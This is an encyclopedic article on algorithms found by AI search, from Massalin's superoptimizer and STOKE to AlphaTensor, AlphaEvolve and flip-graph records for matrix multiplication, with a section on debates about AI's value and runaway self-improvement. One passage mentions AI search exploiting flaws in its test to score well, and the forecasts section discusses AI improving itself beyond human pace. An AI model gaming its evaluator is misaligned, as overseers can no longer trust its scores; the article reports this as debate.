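# AI-discovered algorithms and optimizations in computing and machine learning

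## How a computer can search for an algorithm

An algorithm is a finite series of exact steps that turns an input into an output, such as a way to sort a list, multiply two tables of numbers or set the pumps that cool a building. People wrote nearly all the algorithms now in use. Since the 2010s, and much more since 2022, artificial intelligence (AI) systems have also found some, either by generating many candidates and keeping those that score best or by working out a method from the statement of a problem. They have found shorter sorting routines, ways to multiply matrices with less computation and new rules for training neural networks. Some of these now run in widely used software and in data centres.

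Programs were already searching for other programs in the 1980s, before later systems made the idea well known. The obstacles those early programs ran into explain much about how later systems work.

### Three measures of cost

Three measures are commonly used to compare the efficiency of algorithms. The first is the number of operations at a fixed input size. For example, comparing every pair in a list of 10 names takes 45 comparisons. The second is how that number grows with the input. For n names it is n(n − 1)/2, so doubling a long list roughly quadruples the work. Computer scientists write this as O(n²), or "order n squared". The notation drops constant factors, which is useful in theory but can mislead in practice. A method that takes 1,000n steps scales better than one that takes n² steps, but it is slower whenever n is below 1,000. The third measure is how long the program takes to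 run on a real machine. This is what users notice, but it depends on the processor, the data and the compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions).

These measures can rank programs differently even for a task as small as finding a number's absolute value, which is its size without its sign. The usual machine code has three instructions, which test the number, jump to the end if it is positive, and otherwise negate it. For a Motorola processor, Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) gives a version that has five instructions and no jump. The first three instructions produce a "mask", which is −1 for a negative number and 0 for any other. The fourth flips every bit of the number if the mask is −1, and the fifth subtracts the mask. Starting from −5, the flip gives 4, and subtracting −1 gives 5.

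The three-instruction version is better by instruction count. The two versions are equal in how their number of steps grows, since both take a fixed number whatever the input. The longer version may well be better when timed. Many processors start later instructions before earlier ones have finished, and a jump can force them to discard that work. For this reason, Massalin thought the five-instruction version might be faster on such machines.

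### Three early searches

Any search of this kind has a search space, which is the set of programs, formulas or settings it may propose; an evaluator, which automatically checks and scores these candidates; and a search method, which determines what to try next. Interpreting a score also requires a baseline, an existing method to compare against.

Massalin's superoptimizer used the simplest search method, trying every program in order of length. The user supplied a short machine-language program as the specification. The superoptimizer then generated every one-instruction program from a chosen subset of the processor's instructions, then every two-instruction program, and so on, stopping at the first that computed the same function. Since it had already ruled out every shorter program, a correct result was also the shortest possible using those instructions. One test was the signum function,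 which returns 1, 0 or −1 according to the sign of a number. The compiler's version had nine instructions and clever programmers could write it in six, but the superoptimizer found a version with four.

Massalin's first evaluator turned both programs into logical formulas and compared them. This was exact but slow, at about 40 programs a second, and it limited the search to programs of three instructions. The replacement ran each candidate on a few inputs, picked by hand so that most wrong programs would fail at once. For signum these were −1000, 0 and 456, followed by every number from −1024 to 1024. Testing this way raised the rate to 50,000 programs a second. Very few wrong programs passed the tests, and everything that passed was short enough for Massalin to check by eye. Massalin reported never finding an incorrect program among them, which is good evidence that they were correct but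 not a proof.

The method was limited to short programs because every extra instruction multiplies the number of candidates by the number of instructions available. Massalin saved some work by skipping any sequence already known to have a shorter equivalent, but a program of 12 instructions still took several hours. In *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, Ullrich and Hack (2024) counted the candidates for sorting three numbers with four types of instruction and four registers (the processor's own storage slots). Each instruction can take 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 forms and the shortest correct program has 11 instructions, so there are 64¹¹, or about 7 × 10¹⁹, programs of that length. Trying them all at Massalin's rate would take about 47 million years, and even a machine a million times faster would need 47 years. For sorting four numbers, there are about 10⁴⁰ candidates.

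Genetic programming tries to breed a good program, without guaranteeing that it is the shortest. Sobania, Schweim and Rothlauf (2021), in *Recent Developments in Program Synthesis with Evolutionary Algorithms*, date the first paper to 1985, but the method became widely known through the American computer scientist John Koza, whose book *Genetic Programming* appeared in 1992. Koza represented a program as a tree. A program that returns the smallest of four numbers could have a "minimum" operation at the top and two branches below it, each of which takes the minimum of two inputs. The search begins with a population of random trees, runs each on examples whose correct outputs are known, and scores it by its errors. Trees with better scores are more likely to become parents. Offspring are made by swapping randomly chosen branches between two parents or by replacing a branch with a random new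 one, and the cycle repeats for many generations.

The examples are usually the only check on correctness. Researchers hold some back as a test set to catch programs that merely fit the examples used in the search. A program that passes both sets may still fail on an input in neither.

Genetic programming can write useful small programs, but it does worse on tasks with more structure. Sobania and colleagues reviewed 54 papers that used a common set of 29 exercises meant for novice programmers. By May 2021, versions of the method had solved all but three of the exercises, though success rates varied widely. Results were poorest on exercises that had several subproblems or required a loop or recursion (a procedure that calls itself). A plausible reason is that half of a correct loop often produces output as wrong as no loop at all, so selection has no basis for favouring it. Sobania and colleagues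 therefore urge researchers to score steps towards a solution, such as solved subproblems, as well as the final output.

One partial remedy, lexicase selection, compares programs on one example at a time instead of adding all their errors into a single number. It shuffles the examples, keeps only the programs that do best on the first, then only the best of those on the second, and continues until one program remains or the examples run out. A program that does unusually well on one difficult example can then become a parent even if its total error is high. The survey *Simplification of genetic programs* describes another difficulty, "bloat", in which programs keep growing over the generations without scoring any better. The surplus code takes up memory and slows each evaluation.

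*Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) returned to machine code with a later system, STOKE, which searches for programs for x86 processors, the family found in most PCs. STOKE keeps one current program and repeatedly proposes random changes to it, rather than trying to list every program. A change may replace the operation in one instruction, replace one of the values it works on, swap two instructions, or replace a whole instruction with a new one or a blank. Each program gets a score that combines how wrong its output is with how slow it is expected to be, so lower is better. If a change lowers the score, STOKE accepts it. If a change raises the score by an amount Δ, STOKE accepts it with probability exp(−βΔ), where β is a constant. With the paper's β of 0.1, a change that adds 10 to the score has about a 37% chance of acceptance, and one that adds 50 has less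 than a 1% chance. Accepting some changes that raise the score lets the search move away from a program that no single change would improve.

STOKE checked correctness in two stages. It first ran the candidate on 32 test inputs and counted the output bits that differed from those of the original program, so an almost correct program scored better than a badly wrong one. Schkufza and colleagues could run nearly 500,000 such tests a second, but fewer than 100 formal proofs. STOKE therefore used a theorem prover, software that settles logical questions mechanically, only on candidates that passed every test. The prover checked whether any starting state would make the two programs give different results. Any such state became a new test, and if none existed, the programs were equivalent on all inputs. Timing each candidate would also have taken too long, so STOKE estimated speed by adding up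 the typical delay of each instruction and timed only the best finalists on the machine itself.

The best-known result was a routine for Montgomery multiplication, an operation on very large numbers, from the encryption library OpenSSL. STOKE's version had 11 instructions and ran 1.6 times as fast as the output of the gcc compiler at a high optimization setting, but it was only slightly faster than the version in OpenSSL that an expert had written by hand.

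STOKE had a fixed limit of 50 instructions, and the 2013 version could optimize only code without loops, since the prover compared programs that run straight from start to finish. According to Schkufza and colleagues, building a program from scratch works when the search can discover the right answer in pieces, each of which improves the score. It fails, for example, on the task of rounding a number up to the next power of two. The correct output always has exactly one bit set to 1, so a program that always returns zero is wrong by a single bit in each test and gets a nearly perfect score, although it contains no part of a solution.

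Ullrich and Hack later tried STOKE on sorting three numbers. It found no correct program from scratch, and when they started it from working programs, it never reached the shortest one, which has 11 instructions. The Montgomery routine is the same length, so a program's length is at best a rough guide to whether a random search can find it.

### Later search methods

Reinforcement learning, a way of training a system by trial and reward, treats writing a program as a single-player game. The position is the unfinished program, and each move adds an instruction. A neural network rates the possible moves from each position. When the program is complete, the evaluator returns a reward for correctness and speed, and training makes the moves that led to high rewards more likely. Past attempts therefore guide later ones, unlike in STOKE, whose proposals stayed equally random however long it ran.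 The AI laboratory Google DeepMind used this approach to search for ways to multiply matrices (AlphaTensor, 2022) and for short sorting routines (AlphaDev, 2023).

Meta-learning uses one learning process to find the rule by which another learns. An inner loop trains a model with a candidate rule, for example a formula for how far to adjust each of the model's internal numbers after an error. An outer loop compares the trained models and changes the rule. The rule may be a short formula or a small neural network. Scoring one candidate means training at least one model, which takes a lot of computation, and there is usually no correct answer to verify the rule against. The search tests the rule only on the tasks it uses, so how well the rule works on other tasks has to be tested separately.

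Code evolution keeps the loop of genetic programming but uses a language model, a system trained to predict and produce text, to write the variants. The model receives some of the best programs so far and writes a new one, the evaluator runs and scores it, and good programs go back into the pool. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) evolved a single function inside a fixed program this way, and AlphaEvolve (2025) extended the method to larger pieces of code. One of FunSearch's tasks was online bin packing, in which items arrive one at a time and each must go into a bin immediately. The usual approach is a heuristic, a quick rule with no guarantee of the best result, such as putting each item in the first bin with room for it. FunSearch evolved heuristics that did better than the standard ones on simulated and benchmark data.

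A language model can change a program in ways that make sense to a programmer, which random swaps of branches seldom do. It can also use a written description of the task, which makes it hard to compare fairly with genetic programming. *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (2025) discusses earlier tests in which GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on a language model, had a higher success rate than genetic programming. It points out that Copilot had received written descriptions of the tasks, while genetic programming had only examples of inputs and outputs.

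In the most recent approach, a general-purpose model receives the problem as a researcher would state it, reasons about it at length, and writes an algorithm and an argument that the algorithm works. This approach may involve no population or scoring loop. The argument matters most for claims about how running time grows with input size. Timing a program at a hundred sizes can't establish its running time at the next size up, so a claim about every size needs a proof. Experts can examine the proof, or someone can write it in a formal language and use proof-checking software such as Lean to confirm every step.

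### From a faster part to a faster job

Most searches improve one component of a larger program, and the speedup of the component is nearly always bigger than the end-to-end gain, the saving in the whole job. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, relates the two. Take the old running time of the job as 1. If a share f of that time goes to the component and the component becomes s times faster, the new running time is

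1 − f + f/s.

Suppose a company's nightly report takes 100 seconds, 20 of them spent on sorting, and a search finds a sorting routine twice as fast. Then f = 0.2 and s = 2, and the new time is 1 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9 of the original, or 90 seconds. The routine is 100% faster, but it cuts the report's running time by only 10%. Even a routine that sorted instantly would cut it by only 20%. Reducing the time spent on everything else by 15% would save 12 seconds, which is 2 seconds more than the new sorting routine saves.

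The formula also leaves out the computing time the search takes. STOKE was given half an hour to build new programs and another half hour to speed them up, on a cluster of 40 dual-core processors, to improve routines of at most a few dozen instructions. That would be a waste for code that runs once a night, but an encryption routine that runs constantly on many machines can quickly save more computing time than the search used.

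## Three views of what AI-discovered algorithms are worth

For a single routine, anyone can compare the computing time a search used with the time its result saves. Researchers disagree much more about what AI search is worth as a whole. Some see it as a general source of better algorithms that already improves the machines AI runs on (the general-source view). Others accept that the gains are real but consider them narrow, often achievable with simpler methods, and oversold (the narrow-gains view). Still others accept the discoveries but argue that chips, experiments and time determine how fast AI progresses, so better algorithms have little effect on it (the bottleneck view).

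### A general source of better algorithms

In May 2026, a year after announcing AlphaEvolve, its developers reviewed its record in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). They argued for its value largely from the range of its uses. They and their partners had used the one system to improve software for DNA sequencing, electricity grids, quantum circuits, data storage and delivery routes, and to work on open problems in mathematics. The developers concluded that AlphaEvolve was becoming "a versatile, general-purpose system", a claim that also covers problems nobody has tried it on yet.

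They also argue that the search improves the hardware AI depends on. Google's engineers now regularly use AlphaEvolve in designing TPUs, the company's AI chips. Jeff Dean, chief scientist of Google DeepMind and Google Research, described one circuit it produced as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the next generation of these chips. Gemini, the language model inside AlphaEvolve, runs on TPUs, so the search has helped design hardware for its successors. The examples all come from Google and organizations that work with it, and the announcement gives few details of how the gains were measured.

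In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, give reasons to expect AI to keep finding useful algorithms for computer systems, a large field that includes networks, databases and cloud services. More than a third of the papers at five leading venues in this field have a performance-improving algorithm as their main contribution. Researchers test such an algorithm by installing it, running the system on typical work and measuring the result. They can usually tell whether it has broken anything, for example by checking that a scheduler has assigned every task. The code that needs to change is often short enough for a person to read afterwards. Many researchers also have a simulator, a program that imitates the real system, so even an inefficient search needs few resources.

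Cheng and colleagues tried this with OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. One case involved a "mixture of experts", a language model divided into many parts, only a few of which process any given piece of text. Some parts are busier than others, so the software has to keep redistributing them across the GPUs (the chips that run the model). OpenEvolve found a way to work out the new arrangement five times as fast as the best known method, though this speeds up only the rebalancing step, not the whole model. Another case involved running jobs cheaply on spot instances, spare cloud machines that the provider can take back at short notice. The evolved program saved roughly 30% more than one designed by experts. Most searches took a few hours and cost between a few dollars and a few tens of dollars.

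Cheng and colleagues call these results a lower bound, since different students obtained them without much tuning and the language models keep improving. They expect researchers to spend less time designing algorithms and more time choosing problems. In their survey of 31 PhD students, designing and evaluating algorithms took up a little over 40% of research time. They also foresee a "virtuous cycle" in which AI search improves the systems that AI runs on, which in turn speeds up discovery.

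Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, go further and propose that a language model write a new heuristic for each workload, and another when conditions change. Engineers have traditionally written one heuristic and used it everywhere, although no single heuristic suits every workload. On this view, the search process has lasting value, while any particular algorithm it finds is disposable.

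### Real gains, but narrow and oversold

The most detailed early criticism of AlphaEvolve is *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (Davis, 2025), by Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. Davis began by praising the number of problems on which the system had succeeded and the savings Google reported in its own data centres, though Google gave too little detail to assess those savings. Davis also found it remarkable that AlphaEvolve needed only thousands of candidate programs where FunSearch had needed millions.

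The doubts are about how much the discoveries are worth. AlphaEvolve's best-known result was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers) with 48 multiplications of entries instead of 49. Davis read the method as using complex numbers, which have two parts, even when the matrices contain only ordinary real numbers. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications, so if k of the 48 multiplications are complex, the method needs 48 + 2k ordinary ones. That total would be 50 if only one is complex and 144 if all are, so the new method would need more multiplications than the old one on matrices of real numbers.

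Davis raised a different doubt about the "kissing problem", which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the best known arrangement from 592 spheres to 593, while the proven upper limit is 868. The record of 592 came from a mathematician's study of geometric symmetry, where it took up one paragraph of a 26-page paper. Davis, who noted that he is not a mathematician, thought the older work was more interesting and more likely to lead to further work, because it contained an idea others could reuse.

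Davis also asked for information to put AlphaEvolve's successes in proportion. Its developers had tried more than 50 mathematical problems but published only the 13 in which they improved on the best known solution. They had not said how many hours people spent preparing each problem, how many attempts they made with different settings, or how much computing they used. Because AlphaEvolve has many adjustable settings, outsiders could not tell without this information how much of a result came from the search and how much from the people configuring it. Davis thought a news headline was exactly wrong to call the system "general-purpose", since it can handle only problems whose solutions a computer can generate and score as code. Davis saw no evidence that it would help any science outside mathematics. A year later, Google announced applications to DNA sequencing and quantum circuits.

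Ben Recht, who writes about optimization and machine learning, objects to how algorithms are judged, not to the search for them. In *Galactus the Devourer*, Recht (2026) goes back to 1965, when the mathematician Jack Edmonds found a quick way to pair up the points of a network. Trying every possible pairing takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of points, while Edmonds's method needed at most about n⁴ steps for n points. With 100 points, n⁴ is 100 million, whereas 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Later theorists turned this contrast into a general rule, counting an algorithm as efficient if some fixed power of n bounded its running time and as inefficient if its running time grew exponentially.

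The rule works badly at the extremes. A method that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps passes, although it would need about 10³⁰¹ steps for an input of size 2. Edmonds had warned that a rigid standard could hinder practical work. In Recht's account, the field ignored the warning and produced many "galactic" algorithms, which outperform others only on inputs too large ever to occur. Recht's example is an algorithm that OpenAI announced in October 2026 for satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true. Its running time eventually grows more slowly than any exponential. But according to ChatGPT, which Recht asked to explain the paper, the algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has more than 10^(10²⁵) variables, while the universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Recht's objection holds even if the proof is correct, since a correct theorem about running time can still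 be useless in practice.

### Chips, experiments and time as the limit

People who hold the bottleneck view can accept everything the AlphaEvolve team reports. They dispute the idea that AI systems could improve their own software fast enough to cause runaway progress even on a fixed stock of chips. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, argues that AI research needs experiments and data as well as ideas. If AI produced many times more ideas but the stock of chips for testing them stayed the same, the wait for experiments would soon limit the speed of research. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil compared this to an army with an excellent general and only 100 soldiers.

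Erdil adds that the most important software innovations seem to work only in large training runs. A lab short of computing power might therefore fail to notice a good idea, or gain little from it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly argues that much of the measured improvement in AI software may have come from better data and from running a few such ideas at ever larger scale, rather than from a steady supply of new algorithms.

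Tamay Besiroglu, who took part in the same interview, offered historical evidence. New methods come disproportionately from labs with many GPUs, and several of the most important ones were ways of using hardware better. Software progress in AI also sped up when computing did. Patel objected that two things can rise together without one causing the other, and that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with less computing. Erdil replied that either input can be the bottleneck, so a badly run lab can waste its advantage. He conceded that direct evidence is hard to get, because nobody has cut a whole industry's computing by a factor of 30 to see what happens.

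Erdil called the arguments in the 2025 essay "not very strong" and gave about a 10% chance that, within ten years, AI's algorithmic progress will speed up tenfold for at least a few months with little growth in computing. By November 2026 Erdil was working at Google DeepMind and put the chance of a runaway of this kind within three years at 10–20% (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). The two forecasts describe slightly different events, but the later one gives at least as high a chance in less than a third of the time. In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, put the chance of a runaway within three years above 50%.

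Other writers have since estimated the strength of the loop. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI but estimates that the effect would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The evaluation group METR estimated that AI caused 80% of a recent acceleration in research at the AI company Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half after accounting for the extra computing power that the company's researchers received.

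### Where the views part

Proponents of all three views accept that AI systems have found new algorithms and that some of these save money. They also agree, more than their tone suggests, about when search works. Cheng and colleagues insist on a reliable evaluator, and Davis criticizes AlphaEvolve as narrow because it can do nothing without one. No one disputes that people still choose the problem and build the test. The views also overlap, since someone who expects AI search to work in every branch of engineering can still believe that chips will limit AI progress. The three views lead to different predictions on five questions.

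One point of disagreement is whether AI search beats people and simpler search methods. The general-source view predicts that it will beat both when all use the same evaluator, by a margin that grows as language models improve. The narrow-gains view predicts that much of the advantage will disappear if an expert gives the problem equal attention, or if a simpler search gets the same computing time and the same carefully prepared problem. Davis ran no such comparison, but a fair one would need the missing figures on effort and computing. The bottleneck view depends less on the answer. It suggests that whoever can run the most experiments will tend to find the most, whether people or programs generate the ideas.

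The views also differ on how useful these algorithms are in practice. If the general-source view is right, faster components should produce end-to-end gains that add up across thousands of machines and many improvements. On the narrow-gains view, Amdahl's law should shrink most of those gains, and some theoretical records should have no use at all. On the bottleneck view, a 1% saving in computing is welcome and worth about as much as 1% more chips. According to Besiroglu, the computing used for the largest models had grown at least a billionfold in about a decade, so 1% would hardly alter the trend.

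Transfer, meaning how well a discovery works outside the setting where the search found it, matters most for heuristics and training methods. Dwivedula and colleagues tested it on caches, which hold data in fast storage and need a rule for what to discard when full. Each search generated 500 candidate rules and scored them on one recording of real storage requests. Each of the eight winning rules matched or beat 14 established rules on the recording used to find it. Across the other recordings in the same collection, each beat all 14 in only 14% to 64% of cases, and an established rule called GDSF had the best average. A supporter of the general-source view would call that respectable for rules fitted to a single recording, and would run the search again for the next workload. Supporters of the narrow-gains view expect such drops whenever a search optimizes for its own test. Supporters of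 the bottleneck view are most concerned with transfer from small training runs to large ones, and expect that testing it will often require the large run.

The question of how far discovery depends on a measure also applies to AI research itself. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argues that AI research has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen. Patel is responding to Cindy Wu's objection that most of the job is defining a measure that a system can't game. Patel's position fits the general-source view that people will keep finding ways to score more kinds of work. Wu's fits the narrow-gains view that AI search will stall, or exploit flaws in the test, wherever a good score doesn't guarantee a good result. On the bottleneck view, good measures may exist but take too much compute to use often, because the most informative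 ones require training a large model.

The last question is whether each gain makes the next one easier or faster to find. Cheng and colleagues expect that it will. On the narrow-gains view, improvements remain separate and get harder to find as the easy ones run out, while on the bottleneck view, the feedback loop fades for lack of chips and experiments. The bottleneck view assumes that ideas are a poor substitute for computing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this assumption "not at all obvious", because better researchers could choose and design their experiments more carefully and so need fewer of them. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that methods that help only in large training runs make such an explosion less likely. But Davidson argues that AI companies probably measure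 their progress every few months, and that computing grows too little in that time for this scale dependence to distort their estimates much.

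## Multiplying small matrices: AlphaTensor, its successors and human replies

Matrix multiplication is a clear test of whether AI search beats people and simpler search, because a computer can check any proposed method exactly and researchers agree to measure methods by the number of multiplications they use. Multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, makes up most of the work of running a neural network. People have looked for ways to do it with less computation since the 1960s.

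### Strassen's seven products

The ordinary way to multiply two matrices A and B is to take each row of A with each column of B, multiply the entries in pairs and add the results. For 2 × 2 matrices, the top left entry of the product C is c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁, where the first index gives the row and the second the column. Each of the four entries takes two multiplications, which makes eight. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to manage with seven:

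- m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁
- m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- m₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
- m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)
- m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

The rest is addition and subtraction: c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇, c₁₂ = m₃ + m₅, c₂₁ = m₂ + m₄ and c₂₂ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆. In c₁₂, for example, m₃ contributes a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ and m₅ contributes a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The terms in a₁₁b₂₂ cancel, leaving a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, as required.

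Strassen's method takes 18 additions and subtractions where the ordinary one takes 4, so it is less efficient when the entries are single numbers. It saves work when the entries are themselves large matrices, and any big matrix can be cut into four square blocks that serve as entries. Adding two m × m blocks takes m² steps, while multiplying them the ordinary way takes about m³, so for large blocks, avoiding one multiplication saves more work than the extra additions create. The same method can then be applied to each of the seven block products, using smaller blocks. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so multiplying two of them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. For matrices of size n = 2ᵏ, k rounds of cutting give 7ᵏ multiplications, which equals n to the power log₂7, or about n^2.807. At n = 1,024 that is 282 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion.

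Recursive methods can also start from other matrix sizes. A method that multiplies n × n matrices with r multiplications gives the exponent log r / log n when applied recursively to blocks. To beat Strassen's exponent, a method would have to use at most 21 multiplications for 3 × 3 matrices, 48 for 4 × 4, 91 for 5 × 5 or 152 for 6 × 6.

### From a method to a sum of simple pieces

Mathematicians restate the search for such methods as a problem about a three-dimensional table of numbers, the matrix multiplication tensor. For 2 × 2 matrices, the table has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells, one for each combination of an entry of A, an entry of B and an entry of C. A cell contains 1 if the product of those entries of A and B is one of the terms added to get that entry of C, and 0 otherwise. The eight cells that contain 1 correspond to the eight multiplications in the ordinary method.

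The puzzle is to write this table as a sum of simple pieces called rank-one tensors. Three lists of four numbers, u, v and w, define each piece, whose cell (i, j, k) contains uᵢ × vⱼ × wₖ. Each piece represents one multiplication, between a sum of A's entries weighted by u and a sum of B's entries weighted by v. The product is then added to the entries of C with the weights in w.

Strassen's m₅ is one such piece. It multiplies a₁₁ + a₁₂ by b₂₂, subtracts the result from c₁₁ and adds it to c₁₂, so it has four nonzero cells. Only one, for a₁₂b₂₂ in c₁₂, belongs in the target. The pieces for m₁, m₃ and m₇ cancel the other three.

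If r pieces add up to the target, every product of entries appears in the correct place with the right coefficient, so the pieces form an algorithm with r multiplications. Medley, Gokul and colleagues (2026) explain this argument and its converse, that a method with r multiplications gives r pieces, in *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F2*. The smallest possible r is the rank of the tensor. A proposed answer is quick to check because the 4 × 4 tensor has only 4,096 cells, but finding the fewest pieces is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast general method.

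### AlphaTensor's game

At DeepMind, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the puzzle into a single-player game and trained AlphaTensor to play it. The game starts with the target tensor. On each move, AlphaTensor chooses u, v and w, whose entries are whole numbers from −2 to 2, and subtracts the resulting piece from the current tensor. It succeeds when only zeros remain, because the subtracted pieces then add up to the target. It loses one point per move, so shorter games score better. If it reaches the move limit before succeeding, it loses more points, based on an estimate of how many pieces are left.

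Most interesting versions of this game offer more than a trillion possible moves per turn, compared with at most hundreds in chess or Go, so AlphaTensor's neural network proposes only a sample of them. The network also estimates how many more moves are needed to finish the game from a given position. A tree search then tries out sequences of moves, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions or that the search has seldom explored. AlphaTensor plays the move that comes out best, and the network is trained further on the finished games.

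Fawzi and colleagues made training easier in two ways. They created 5 million practice problems with known solutions by adding random pieces together, which is far easier than breaking a tensor into pieces. They also rewrote the target in about 100,000 coordinate systems, since a solution in any of them can be converted back into an ordinary method. Training took a week, with 64 cores of Google's AI chips updating the network and 1,600 programs playing games.

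AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's method and the best known method for 3 × 3 matrices, a 23-multiplication method that Julian Laderman found in 1976. It also set several records, including cutting the number of multiplications for a 4 × 5 matrix times a 5 × 5 matrix from 80 to 76. Its most famous result was a method for 4 × 4 matrices that uses 47 multiplications. The previous record, 49, came from Strassen's method and had lasted half a century.

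The 47-multiplication method works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1. Because 1 + 1 = 0 there, an unwanted term in an entry cancels if it occurs an even number of times. With ordinary numbers the same method gives wrong answers. AlphaTensor did not get below 49 multiplications for ordinary 4 × 4 matrices, though it found more than 14,000 ways to reach 49 that differ from using Strassen's method twice.

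### Flip graphs

AlphaTensor also reduced the number of multiplications for 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2 to 96, from the 98 in Sedoglavic and Smirnov's *The tensor rank of 5×5 matrices multiplication is bounded by 98* (2021). Within days, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer, at Johannes Kepler University in Linz, Austria, announced a method with 95. In their title, they named AlphaTensor's algorithm after the initials of its 13 authors and called it "still not the end of the story".

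Kauers and Moosbauer (2022) then explained how they had done it in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication*. They start from a working method and repeatedly change two products at a time. Suppose a method multiplies x by y and adds the result to an entry p of C, and multiplies x by z and adds that to an entry q. A "flip" replaces x × y with x × (y + z), still added to p. This puts an extra x × z into p, so the new method subtracts x × z from p as well as adding it to q. The answer and the number of multiplications stay the same, but the products are different.

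After enough flips, two products may share two of their three parts. If x × y and x × z both go to p, the single product x × (y + z) can replace them. This replacement, called a "reduction", saves one multiplication. The flip graph is the network of all correct methods, linked by flips and reductions. The search is a random walk through this network and involves no learning. Every step keeps the method correct, so the program has no wrong candidates to discard.

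For 2 × 2 matrices, the shortest route from the ordinary method to Strassen's has eight steps. For 3 × 3, more than 95% of walks of up to 10 million steps reached 23 multiplications, and none reached 22. Tomar (2026), in *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23*, has since proved that none could have, because 23 is the minimum modulo 2. The proof also shows that 23 is the minimum for any method that has whole-number coefficients and works on blocks, and the proof checker Lean has confirmed it.

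Kauers and Moosbauer searched modulo 2 because products share parts more often when there are only two numbers to choose from. They then tried to "lift" the results to ordinary numbers by adjusting each method's coefficients to make it correct modulo 4, then modulo 8, and so on, until they could read off whole numbers or fractions. One method for 5 × 5 matrices could be lifted this way, and its 97 multiplications beat the old record of 98 for ordinary numbers. They also had more than 100,000 methods for 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but none could be lifted even to arithmetic modulo 4.

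A walk can also reach a region with no reductions nearby. To help it escape, later researchers added a step that makes the method one multiplication longer, and they reduced the number of multiplications for 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2 to 94.

*Flip Graphs with Symmetry and New Matrix Multiplication Schemes* (Moosbauer and Poole, 2025) restricted the search to symmetric methods, in which every piece (u, v, w) appears along with (v, w, u) and (w, u, v). Strassen's method has this symmetry: m₁ stays the same when its lists rotate, and the other six products form two groups of three. Flipping three pieces at once makes the search smaller and faster. It found a 5 × 5 method with 93 multiplications in a few minutes on a laptop. It also found a 6 × 6 method with 153 multiplications, down from the previous record of 160, in half an hour on a machine with 160 processor cores. Both methods work for ordinary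 numbers. With one fewer multiplication, the 6 × 6 method would have a lower exponent than Strassen's.

Flip-graph searches have continued to set records. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Wood, 2025) allowed the search to move between matrices of different shapes and improved the records for about thirty formats. Medley and colleagues ran more than a billion search steps a second on one GPU and reduced the number of multiplications needed for 7 × 7 matrices modulo 2 from 248 to 245.

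### 48 multiplications, and an objection from 1970

The record for multiplying ordinary 4 × 4 matrices remained 49 multiplications until May 2025, when Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve's method with 48, which used complex numbers.

The announcement met an objection: fewer multiplications had sufficed long before. In *New 4x4 algorithm found*, a thread on the forum of the programming language Julia, one poster wondered whether matrices of real numbers already had something better. In a sense they did, since Abraham Waksman had needed only 46 multiplications in 1970. Waksman built on an identity found by Shmuel Winograd:

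a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂.

The right-hand side has three multiplications instead of two, but a₁a₂ involves only A, so it can be calculated once for a whole row of C. Similarly, b₁b₂ can be calculated once for a whole column. For 4 × 4 matrices this takes 32 + 8 + 8 = 48 multiplications, which Waksman reduced to 46.

However, expanding the brackets gives b₂a₂ where the answer needs a₂b₂. The two are equal when the entries are numbers but usually differ when the entries are blocks, because the order of multiplication matters for matrices. Waksman's method therefore fails on blocks, so it can't be applied recursively to lower the exponent. The objection is correct for a single pair of 4 × 4 matrices of numbers, where 46 is fewer than 48. It doesn't affect the comparison with Strassen's method, whose products always keep the part from A on the left.

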